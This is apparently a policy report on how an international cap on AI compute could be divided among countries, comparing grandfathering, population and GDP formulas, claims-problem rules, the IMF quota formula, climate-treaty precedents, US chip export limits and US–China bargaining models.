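The case for grandfathering is that companies bought their chips lawfully and planned around them, and that a new agreement should disrupt those plans as little as possible. Grandfathering also requires the smallest concessions from the states best able to wreck a deal. American negotiators and the cloud companies would presumably argue for it. Military planners sometimes reason the same way. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states could agree to hold their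 military capabilities at roughly the current level, but warns that such a guarantee could become insufficient if AI progress made the states' technology and economies diverge too far.

The property argument is weaker than it looks, because owners paid for their chips but not for the scarcity that a cap would create. Permission to run a chip would become more valuable because every signatory, including those with almost no chips, had agreed to the cap. It isn't obvious why the largest current owners should get all of that extra value.

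Grandfathering also rewards countries for rushing to buy chips before the baseline date. Suppose a state holds 10% of the world's compute and negotiators announce that they will count chips in a year. If the state can acquire another 10% of the total by then, it doubles its quota for as long as the formula lasts. Those chips would come mostly out of other countries' shares, because manufacturers are already producing close to their maximum, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future. If the formula gave equal weight to holdings, population and GDP, the same purchase would raise the state's quota by only 3.3 percentage points instead of 10, so a mixture weakens the incentive without removing it.

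Such a rule would also penalize early restraint. A government or company that slowed its purchases over safety concerns before any treaty existed would receive a smaller quota than a rival that had kept buying.

Negotiators could avoid the rush by choosing a date that has already passed. But a date one year back would leave out more than half the present stock, and states that had just finished large data centres would object. Averaging several years of holdings has a similar effect. Europe 2031 lists very large planned projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil totalling almost 24 gigawatts, against a world total of about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. The governments of these countries would want a late baseline, or credit for construction already under way.

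Even with a fixed date, countries would disagree about whether to count chips that haven't been installed yet, much as they disagreed over the *Mutsu*. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were operating, assuming installation takes three months. A treaty based on sales would therefore count about 25% more compute than one based on working machines, and most of the difference would go to the most recent buyers.

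One current case shows how much such definitions could affect a country's count. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports to the mainland. An H200 has the same 8-bit speed as an H100, so the stockpile equals about 3% of all compute sold by the end of 2025. Hong Kong is part of China but a separate customs territory, so a count based on mainland customs records would miss these chips. A count by owner would depend on whether the Chinese buyers had taken legal possession.

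Whether computing power is counted by owner or by location would also change which countries gain from grandfathering. The United States would prefer to count by owner, since its companies have many data centres abroad. Host countries such as Malaysia would prefer to count by location. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find similar reversals elsewhere in the industry. They record nine positions in the AI supply chain for Switzerland when counting by company headquarters, but only one when counting by where the activity takes place. For Vietnam, the counts are one and four. They caution that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its activity proves government control by itself.

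Companies could also rearrange ownership on paper. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a technology company may share a data centre with outside investors through a joint venture or a special-purpose company. Epoch attributes such chips informally, which is fine for research, but a treaty would need a legal test, and companies would structure new ventures to pass it.

A country could also gain from the choice of unit. Europe 2031 puts China's current share of the world's compute at 11.5% in gigawatts of electric power but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt. Chinese negotiators could more than double their country's measured share by persuading the others to measure compute in gigawatts.

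### Population

Dividing by population treats every person as having an equal claim, whatever their country has built or earned. India and most African states would gain the most. India's quota would be about 45 times its present holdings, and the combined share of the countries outside the four largest blocs would rise from 13% of the cap to 55%.

One objection is that many of these countries couldn't use their quotas. If the cap were 20 million H100e, India's 18% would be 3.6 million. At the H100's launch price of about $34,000, buying the chips it doesn't already have would cost India nearly $120 billion, or about 3% of its annual GDP, excluding buildings and electricity. A per-person quota is therefore worth much more to a poor country if it can lease the quota to others.

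Another objection is that people can benefit from AI without having chips in their own country. Someone in Lagos can use a model that runs in Virginia, but only as long as the model's owners keep serving Lagos. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's compute, and the same reasoning applies to Africa or South Asia.

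Population is much harder to manipulate than chip holdings, since no country is going to raise its birth rate to get more chips. Still, the figures are uncertain in some of the countries that would gain most. Nigeria, for example, went almost two decades after its 2006 census without holding another. The date of the figures also matters, because China's population is falling while India's and Nigeria's are growing. China would want to fix the figures once, and the other two would want regular updates.

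### GDP

GDP is a rough measure of how much economic activity a country could improve with AI, and of how much it would lose by going without. Allocating compute by GDP appeals to rich countries that have bought few chips, especially the EU, whose share would rise from 5% to 18%. Europe 2031 already uses GDP as its benchmark. In its more ambitious scenario, Europe as a whole triples its share of world compute to 15% by 2031, on the way to matching its roughly 25% share of world GDP.

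A critic could say that allocating by GDP is a milder form of grandfathering, since it rewards past growth much as allocating by existing holdings rewards past purchases. The two criteria could also produce more similar shares over time. If AI raises output mainly in countries with a lot of compute, a formula that uses updated GDP figures would give those countries larger quotas.

Negotiators would have to choose an exchange rate before calculating shares based on GDP. Market rates convert each country's GDP into dollars at the rate at which its currency trades. Purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for differences in local prices, such as a haircut costing less in China than in the United States. According to Statistics Times (2026), which uses IMF data, US GDP is $11.2 trillion larger than China's at market rates but $11.7 trillion smaller at PPP. If quotas depended only on GDP, switching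 from market rates to PPP would cut the American quota from 26% to about 15% of the cap and raise China's from 17% to about 20%.

Both sides would have a reasonable argument. Market GDP better reflects what a country can buy, because chips sell for dollars on a world market. PPP better reflects the amount of work that people in a country do, which AI would assist. With equal weights for the three criteria, switching from market GDP to PPP matters less. The United States' share would fall from 34% to 30%, and China's would rise from 15% to 16%.

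National GDP figures are also open to large revisions. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) records that Nigeria's latest overhaul of its statistics raised its 2019 GDP by 40.8%, partly by counting informal businesses and the digital economy for the first time. Such revisions are proper, but a GDP formula would give every finance ministry a reason to look for unrecorded activity. The IMF also changed the exchange rate it uses for Iran from 2018 onward, and it publishes no figures for Syria after 2011. A treaty would need an outside body to make such judgments. Ordinary revisions to the world total are minor by comparison. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) put 2026 output at $126.3 trillion, about 2% above the forecast of six months earlier.

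### Dividing a shortfall

The weighted formula starts from the cap and divides it. Negotiators could instead start from what each party says it is owed, and decide how to share the shortfall when the claims add up to more than the cap. Economists call this a claims problem, or a bankruptcy problem, because a court faces it when a failed company owes its creditors more than it has. Barry O'Neill set out the modern mathematical version in 1982.

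Suppose three states claim 80, 12 and 8 units of compute, and the cap is 50. The claims add up to 100, so the states must give up 50 between them.

| Claim | Proportional division | Constrained equal awards | Constrained equal losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Proportional division gives every party the same fraction of its claim, here one half. Each unit claimed counts equally, no matter who claims it. When the claims are existing holdings, proportional division is called grandfathering.

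Constrained equal awards gives every party the same amount, but never more than it claimed. An equal split would be 16.7 each. The two smaller states claimed less than that, so they get their full 12 and 8, and the largest gets the remaining 30. This rule treats the parties as equals and puts the whole cut on the one with the most. A uniform ceiling on national holdings works the same way, because states below the ceiling are unaffected and states above it must reduce their holdings to that level.

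Constrained equal losses makes every party give up the same amount, but never more than its whole claim. An equal share of the loss would again be 16.7, more than either of the two smaller states has. They lose everything, a total of 20, and the largest state loses the other 30. The rule treats equal sacrifice as fair, but it leaves small holders with nothing whenever the cut is deep, so it's hard to imagine them signing. Even a handful of chips can matter to a university that uses them for medical research, though a defender of the rule could reply that so few are useless for frontier AI anyway.

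The three rules produce very different results from the same claims, but the choice of claims can matter even more. Suppose claims are based on Epoch's shares and the cap is half of current holdings. Constrained equal awards, the harshest of the three rules for the largest holder, would let everyone else keep what they had and leave the United States with 22 of the 50 units, or 44% of the cap. The equal-weight formula would give it only 34%, because two of the formula's three criteria ignore how many chips a country has. A small state would therefore be making a mistake if it spent its effort arguing for a generous rule while accepting holdings as the basis for claims.

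States can also easily inflate their claims if these rest on plans or stated needs. Suppose the state with a claim of 12 announces a building programme and claims 60 instead. Its award rises from 6 to about 20 under proportional division, from 12 to 21 under equal awards, and from nothing to 15 under equal losses. Under equal awards, the state with a claim of 80 would gain nothing by exaggerating, since it already gets less than it claims.

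Under equal awards, large claimants can gain by splitting up. If the state with a claim of 80 could register as four states with claims of 20 each, the four would together receive 33.6 instead of 30. No country will break itself up to get a larger share, but the EU could choose to claim as 27 members instead of one bloc, and any other group of states that had pooled its chips could also choose to claim separately.

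### The IMF quota formula

The IMF has the best-known working example of a weighted formula for dividing something valuable among nearly all the world's governments. Each member has a quota, which determines how much money it contributes, most of its voting power, and how much it can normally borrow. Since 2008 the IMF has calculated what each member's share should be from four variables, each as a percentage of the world total:

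calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)<sup>0.95</sup>, rescaled so that all the shares add up to 100%

The GDP variable gives 60% weight to GDP at market exchange rates and 40% to GDP at PPP exchange rates, averaged over three years. Openness is the sum of a country's international payments and receipts for goods, services, income and transfers, averaged over five years. Variability measures how much a country's receipts from abroad and net capital flows fluctuate, as a sign that it might need to borrow. Reserves are its official stocks of foreign currency, gold and similar assets. The formula is simpler and more transparent than the previous method, as the IMF said when it introduced it. Until then, the staff had combined the results of five formulas.

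If a compute quota were based only on GDP, using the IMF's blend of 60% GDP at market exchange rates and 40% GDP at purchasing power parity, the United States would get about 21% and China about 18%. These shares are close enough that both governments might find them easier to defend at home than shares based on either measure alone.

The exponent of 0.95, known as the compression factor, shifts shares from large members to small ones. If two countries have weighted averages of 20% and 0.1%, a ratio of 200 to 1, raising both to the power of 0.95 reduces the ratio to about 153 to 1. IMF staff have also simulated compression factors of 0.925 and 0.975, which would make it about 134 and 175 to 1 respectively. Compression changes the ratio between countries of similar size only slightly. Under the equal-weight compute formula, for example, it would lower the ratio of the American to the Indian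 quota from 4.7 to about 4.4. Compression also gives a group of countries a larger total share if they are counted separately. Before rescaling, 27 equal countries would get about 18% more in total than a single country of the same combined size.

Politics shaped the formula from the beginning. The American economist Raymond Mikesell, who wrote the first version for the US Treasury in 1943, later recalled that his superiors had told him roughly what quotas it should produce, with the United States first and its main wartime allies next. He then tried variables and weights until the results came close. Compute negotiators would be tempted to do the same, since anyone with a spreadsheet can find weights that produce a share agreed on in advance. Such a formula may still be useful, because it gives each government a principle to cite at home and settles the shares of the many smaller states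 that nobody has time to bargain with one by one.

Members also keep arguing over the variables. Many want to drop variability, which they consider a poor guide to who will need a loan. IMF staff left it out of every reform they simulated in a later update of the data. In that update, the existing formula gave emerging and developing countries 48.7% of quotas. A per-person rule would give them about 85%, their share of the world's population.

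The calculated shares are also only advisory. Members' actual quotas change slowly, through negotiated reviews, and China's is only about half of what the formula gives it. A 2025 Boston University report on the formula refers to such gaps as "out-of-lineness" (OOL). To make agreement easier, IMF staff have considered adding elements outside the formula, such as distributing part of a quota increase by GDP and limiting how far any member's share may fall. A compute treaty could use similar limits to reassure the largest holders, but the formula would then have less influence on the final shares.

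### Emissions: grandfathering, equal shares and convergence

Climate negotiators have argued about existing use and population for more than thirty years. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi argued that the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon belonged equally to everyone, and that each country should get a share in proportion to its population. They rejected the idea that India and China should share the blame for climate change on the basis of their total emissions. They also thought it unjust to count the methane from a poor farmer's rice field in the same way as the exhaust from an American car.

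In practice, governments mostly chose grandfathering. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets for industrialised countries as percentages of their own 1990 emissions. The EU accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level and Australia could increase by 8%. The US never ratified the treaty. The baseline year came just before the Soviet economy collapsed. Russia's emissions then fell by around a third, so it received a large surplus of allowances without doing anything for the climate. Critics called this surplus "hot air".

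Few philosophers defend grandfathering, but Luc Bovens drew on John Locke's theory of property in 2011 to argue that people who began using a common resource in good faith, when it was plentiful, may keep some claim to continue once it becomes scarce. This argument supports a limited allowance for past use more than a permanent one. It also fits chips better than carbon in one respect, because chips, unlike the atmosphere, are manufactured.

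The best-known compromise is "contraction and convergence", which Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute developed in the 1990s. World emissions contract to a safe level while national shares move gradually from existing levels to equal emissions per person. This is the weighted formula with only the first two criteria. Each year the weight on existing use falls, from 1 at the start to 0 by an agreed date, while the weight on population rises from 0 to 1. Proposals of this kind often fix the population figures at a certain year, so that no country gains from later population growth. Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution endorsed the approach in 2000. The British government based its first goal of a 60% cut by 2050 on the commission's calculation, which assumed convergence in that year.

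Convergence would be much more drastic for compute than for carbon. An average American emits about seven times as much carbon dioxide as an average Indian, but on the holdings in the table, the United States has more than 700 times as much AI compute per person as India. If shares converged steadily over ten years, the American share of the cap would fall from 72% to 38% after five years and 4% after ten, while China's would rise from 10% to 17% over the full decade. China would overtake the United States early in the ninth year. An American government seems very unlikely to agree to that, even if the convergence started gradually.

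A compute agreement could soften this by converging on a mixture, such as the one in the equal-weight column, instead of on population alone. The American share would then fall from 72% to 34% but remain more than twice China's. Unlike a climate budget, the cap might also grow, so the United States could keep as many chips as it has now even as its share fell.

No global climate agreement has adopted equal shares per person or a convergence formula. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each government set its own target. Developing countries had reason to be wary of convergence, because it ignored rich countries' past emissions and let those countries keep more than an equal share for decades longer. This complaint applies less directly to compute, because old chips wear out, while past emissions stay in the air and keep doing harm. But the leading countries would still keep the knowledge and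 income they had gained from their larger shares during the transition.

### Formulas in the compute literature

Nobody appears to have published a formula of this kind for dividing a compute cap among states. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, confirm that most treaty proposals limit single training runs. They leave global inequality out of their review because the proposals do not directly address it. A table in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the limits in eight newer proposals but contains no national shares. Four of the proposals leave the numbers open. The other four would prohibit training runs above limits that range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and some also limit processing speed.

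*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances for computation. In its mathematical model, companies use fewer operations than they would without the scheme. But the allowances would go to companies rather than countries, so the scheme doesn't address how rival governments would agree on their shares.

European policy advice comes closest to a national share, though as a target for building and not as a legal limit. RAND advises the EU to set its compute goals as a percentage of world capacity instead of comparing them with what Europe already has. The world's factories can't make many more chips in the short run, so even without a treaty, Europe would gain share at other regions' expense. Europe 2031 estimates that if Europe reached 15%, about 9 of the 10 extra percentage points would come from the United States, about 1.5 from China and a small amount from everyone else. (The figures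 are rounded, so they add up to slightly more than 10.)

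## US chip export limits as trials of compute quotas

No government has accepted a compute quota, but the United States has written several numerical limits on other countries' AI chips into its export rules. It can do this because American companies design most AI chips and because the US government claims legal authority over chips made abroad with American technology. The limits bind sellers, who need licences from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The countries subject to the limits had no vote on them, and the United States set no limit on its own total number of chips. Even so, US officials had to choose a unit, a number and a list of exceptions, as treaty drafters would.

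### The Diffusion Framework

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the only rule so far that gave most countries a compute allowance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan, could buy AI chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect BIS to refuse the most advanced chips. Every other country got an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

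This allocation capped a country's stock of chips, but officials would count only chips exported from January 2025 onward, so a country could keep its older chips on top of the allocation. Chips that failed, or that their owners resold or moved elsewhere, stopped counting. Licence applicants had to show a firm purchase order, and licences generally lasted one year. Both requirements made it harder for a company to use up a country's allocation with chips it might never buy.

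Equal allocations don't account for a country's existing chips, population or GDP. India and Malta were both in the middle group, and 50,000 H100s would be one for every 29,000 Indians or every 11 Maltese. BIS wanted to let middle-group countries develop any AI model short of the frontier while keeping the largest clusters in places it considered safe, rather than to divide compute fairly. A government could get up to twice the allocation by promising to protect the chips in line with American security interests.

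Large companies could get much more.

| Holder in a middle-group country | Limit in millions of TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One small buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| All ordinary licensed buyers together, 2025–27 | 790 | 50,000 |
| The same, after government assurances | up to 1,580 | 100,000 |
| One approved national company, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
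| One approved national company, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

An approved national company was one that had passed a security review by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies. The ceiling on its computing power rose every quarter until the start of 2027, at a pace meant to keep it about twelve months behind the cluster needed to train the most advanced models. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips sent to approved companies did not count against the host country's allocation. Several such companies could operate in the same country, and by 2027 each could hold more than six times as much computing power as all the country's ordinary licensed buyers together.

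Small orders were another way around the allocation. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that these orders did not count against national limits either. Thirty buyers each placing the largest such order could therefore import more compute in one year than the country's three-year allocation.

Companies from the United States and its 18 partners could apply for a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute within that group of countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Google, with roughly 5 million H100e, could have put up to 350,000 in one middle-group country, seven times the ordinary allocation.

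These percentages had an advantage over the fixed TPP limits because the amounts they allowed grew with each company, and nobody had to forecast the market. The fixed limits depended on guesses about chips and AI models up to three years ahead, and BIS declined to set any for later years. With so many exceptions, a country's real ceiling would have depended mostly on how many approved companies chose to build there.

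Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, until BIS removed it in November 2026. BIS had set up a public table showing how much of its allocation each country had used. It last updated the table on 15 January 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register, so there is no record of how the counting would have worked.

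### 500,000 chips a year for the United Arab Emirates

After dropping the framework, the US government negotiated with countries individually. The framework had placed the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in its middle group. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. A fifth would go to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, one year's imports would have been ten times what the framework allowed the UAE over three years.

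Critics of such a limit object that a fixed number of chips allows more compute each time the chips improve. Nvidia's B200, from the generation on sale when Reuters reported the deal, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so half a million B200s equal about 1.1 million H100e. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, performs about 17,500 trillion, so half a million of those equal about 4.4 million H100e. The compute allowed each year would therefore grow almost fourfold without any new negotiation.

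World compute has been growing faster than the speed of individual chips, so without a cap, a promise of a fixed number of chips would give the UAE a shrinking share of the total. Under a fixed cap, keeping the same promise would require a larger share with each chip generation, and other countries would have to give up some of theirs.

A limit on chips also has to define what counts as one chip. Blackwell and Rubin processors each combine two large pieces of silicon in one package. In March 2025 Nvidia started counting each piece as a separate processor in the names of its future systems, but in early 2026 it went back to counting packages. If each piece counted as a chip, the UAE would get half as much compute.

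The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) lists who may receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence, but does not limit the number of chips. The US and UAE governments may have kept a limit in an unpublished agreement. Since July 2026 the list has included government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires in April 2027 unless the bureau gives notice otherwise.

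### Half of American H200 sales

For China, Washington instead used a ratio. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended BIS's presumption of refusal for qualifying exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. To qualify, an exporter must show that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The US total runs from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application. BIS decides case by case, so meeting this limit does not guarantee a licence.

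The rule also restricts the performance of each chip, much as the Washington treaty limited the size of each battleship. A chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips. When chips are scarce, this condition could stop exports well before they reach the 50% limit.

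Estimates of how many chips the 50% test allows range from about 850,000 to more than 2 million. Nvidia doesn't publish its H200 sales by country, so each estimate starts from a guess about the American total. The lower estimate implies that American customers had received about 1.7 million H200s, and the higher one more than 4 million.

Counting more products is one way to reach the higher figure. The binding clause identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications. The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP but different memory, so each would have its own allowance. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had sold about 4 million chips of the Hopper family, which includes both models, outside China. Half of that is 2 million, and qualifying AMD chips could raise the total. But only chips used in the United States count. If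 the United States had the same share of Hopper sales as it has of all AI compute, 72%, the allowance for the whole family would be about 1.4 million. An estimate near 850,000 for the H200 alone therefore looks closer to the clause's wording.

The cap also depends on the period over which American sales are counted. Treating the 50% as a yearly limit would give a lower number, because American buyers have been moving to newer chips. Including expected American sales would give a higher one. The rule's introduction refers to "aggregate shipments" while the binding clause counts TPP, but the difference would matter only if an exporter pooled fast and slow models, since all H200s have the same TPP.

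The limit is tied to American sales of the same product, so the allowance for H200s stops growing as Americans stop buying them, however many newer chips they buy. A chip designed only for the Chinese market would have an allowance of zero.

If each H200 counts as one H100e, the low end of the range, 850,000 chips, would nearly double the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies had bought through official channels by the end of 2025. The high end, 2 million, would triple that total. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026.

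*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that US licenses allowed each approved company up to about 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside mainland China. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 on the mainland by August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and that Beijing then restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each.

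In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, that would be about 70,000 chips, or more if Nvidia charged less. The company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then announced that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

The roughly 600,000 H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with these figures. At the same price, they would be worth about $20 billion, more than eight times the quarter's sales. Nvidia may have sold most of them in other quarters or not yet recorded the sales, or the reported number may be too high. They would count toward the 50% limit because American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. If the limit is 850,000, they would use about 70% of it without giving mainland companies any compute at home.

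### Ten percent of American compute

In 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, proposed a broader limit that would hold China's total AI compute to 10% of America's. The 50% rule compares sales of one product, which exporters can check in their own records. Moolenaar's ratio would require measuring both countries' total compute, and existing estimates disagree on whether China is already over the limit.

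| What the estimate counts | China's compute as a share of America's |
| --- | --- |
| Official purchases, by owner | about 7% |
| Official purchases plus Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips | about 11% |
| Chips by country of destination | about 14% |
| Compute within Chinese users' reach, from ChinaTalk | about 20% (range 13% to 34%) |

These percentages are based on an American share of world compute of 71% or 72%, so 10% of American compute is about 1.4 million H100e. If only official purchases by Chinese companies count, the United States could approve about 400,000 more H200s. By ChinaTalk's central estimate, China already has 2.8 million H100e, twice the limit. People would have good reason to prefer whichever count supports the level of exports they want.

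The American total is also uncertain, because the United States has no public register of the AI chips in its data centres. If the total keeps growing at its recent rate, a limit for China based on a six-month-old figure would be more than a third too low.

Even with perfect data, Washington would control only its own exports, which are just part of China's chip supply. As Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers made more chips, the United States would have to approve fewer exports to keep the ratio at 10%. Once Chinese production alone passed 10%, even blocking all exports would not enforce the limit. An agreed ratio could avoid this problem only if China limited its own factories, which depends on whether Beijing would accept an unequal share.

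Moolenaar's 2026 bill instead tied exports to the performance of Chinese-made chips. Performance is easier to measure than a country's stock of chips, because a laboratory can test a single Huawei chip. Officials would still have to decide whether a Chinese chip sets the standard when its maker announces it or only once factories produce it in large numbers.

A performance test is a much weaker quota, though, since it limits how powerful each chip may be but not how many a country may buy. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, has a TPP of about 2,400, so a buyer who couldn't get an H200 could match its TPP with seven H20s. The link also rewards Chinese progress, since each better chip from Huawei would let American companies sell more powerful chips.

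### The worldwide rules of 2026

BIS tried once more to replace the Diffusion Framework with another worldwide rule. It sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government had earlier promised, in its regulatory agenda, a more streamlined framework for exporting American AI technology.

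The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, sets no national allocations. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely smuggling routes. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Framework, which the bureau notes was never enforced.

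The interim final rule's main new threshold applies to data centres' users. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. That is about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing access to future exports. Chips that run commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

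This limit is the first American one to count compute by who uses it, so it covers chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. But the threshold applies to each data centre, or to a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected facilities without triggering it. To stop this, BIS would have to add up each customer's use across competing cloud companies. It would also have to distinguish recommendation systems from other AI, which often runs on the same kinds of chips.

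### Counting, exceptions and the reactions of limited states

None of the limits that became rules required a count of existing chips. The Diffusion Framework started each country's count at zero, the H200 rule compares sales of the same product, and the November rule is based on what each data centre supplies. Sellers' records provide much of the information needed for these rules, but they would not be enough for a limit on total holdings, which would have to include smuggled chips and those that China makes for itself.

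Exceptions to the export limits were partly a way to get cooperation. Under the Diffusion Framework, companies gained access by accepting security checks, and governments by giving assurances. A treaty could do the same, since a country might accept inspections in return for a larger quota. But if each approved company's chips stay outside the national total, as they did in the framework, nobody can know the worldwide total in advance. A treaty with a real cap would have to count every exempted chip against somebody's quota.

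The framework's middle group included countries that considered themselves close American allies. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, and Poland, Portugal and Austria were among those left out. On the day the White House announced the rule, two European commissioners issued a joint statement objecting to limits on some member states. Morrison Foerster describes protests from partners and industry as part of the background to the rule's withdrawal, though the change of president probably mattered at least as much. The rule's stated aim of keeping American technological leadership must have made the limits harder to accept, since it gave other countries reason to see them as protection for the leader.

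The UAE did much better by bargaining alone than it would have under the uniform allocation. This would give other rich countries a reason to hold out for special arrangements in treaty talks. Smaller trading centres have fewer options. Singapore is reviewing the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

China's response to the H200 rule was the most surprising, because Beijing kept out chips that Chinese companies wanted and Washington was willing to let them buy. The government seems to have preferred having less compute for a while to relying on a supplier that could change the limit at any time. It had some grounds for this, since Washington had adopted three different policies on the H200's generation of chips in four years. A treaty quota might be worth more to China than an export licence of the same size,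 but only if the United States could not withdraw it alone.

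## Whether rival powers would accept unequal shares

The United States and China would both have to agree to a cap on computing power. If quotas were proportional to the computing power each country has now, the American quota would be about seven times the Chinese one. Whether China would sign such a treaty depends on what it expects to happen without one and on how much it minds being behind. The United States would have to decide how much of its lead to give up.

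### The bargaining problem

A government deciding whether to sign compares its share under the deal with its no-deal value, which is what it expects to get if the talks fail. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out how two rational bargainers would divide the benefits of an agreement. He assumed that they waste nothing of value, that two parties in identical positions get the same, that the units each uses to measure its benefits don't matter, and that removing an option nobody would have chosen doesn't change the result. The only division that meets all these conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their no-deal values.

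Suppose, for illustration, that a deal is worth 100 in total, and that without it the United States would get 55 and China 10. The total without a deal is only 65 because a race costs both sides money and exposes both to danger, so the deal creates an extra 35. If the two sides can shift value freely between them, Nash's solution gives each half of the extra, or 17.5. The United States ends up with 72.5 and China with 27.5.

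Now suppose Chinese factories learn to make competitive AI chips, raising China's no-deal value by 15 points to 25. The deal then creates only 20 extra points, and each side gets 10 of them. China's share of the total rises by 7.5 points to 35, leaving 65 for the other side. Chip factories would therefore strengthen Beijing's position in the talks even if the treaty later limited what they could make.

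These are shares of value, not of chips. Part of a cap's value is a lower risk that somebody loses control of an AI system, and both countries would get that benefit however they divided the compute. If that benefit is worth 20 to each country and compute provides the other 60, the United States needs 52.5 of the 60 to reach its total of 72.5, and China needs 7.5 to reach 27.5, a ratio of 7 to 1. With the stronger Chinese fallback, the figures are 45 and 15, or 3 to 1. The first ratio matches present holdings only by coincidence. The example shows how a modest change in no-deal values can more than halve the compute ratio.

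The more patient side in a negotiation may also get a larger share. In a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns making offers, and a side that discounts the future half as fast as the other gets about two-thirds of the gains. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) describes China as working on its long-term position instead of seeking breakthroughs with President Trump. If so, China might hold out for more than half the gains.

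### Relative gains

Nash's bargainers care only about what they get themselves. Many scholars of international relations object that rival states also care about who gets more, since today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. Kenneth Waltz made this argument in 1979, and in 1988 Joseph Grieco put it into a formula:

value to a state = V − k × (W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its rival's, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. A state with a k of 0 considers only its own payoff. The table applies this to the first example and adds a deal that divides the extra 35 in proportion to current compute.

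| | United States | China | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deal | 55 | 10 | 45 |
| Extra value split equally | 72.5 | 27.5 | 45 |
| Extra value split 7 to 1 | 85.6 | 14.4 | 71.2 |

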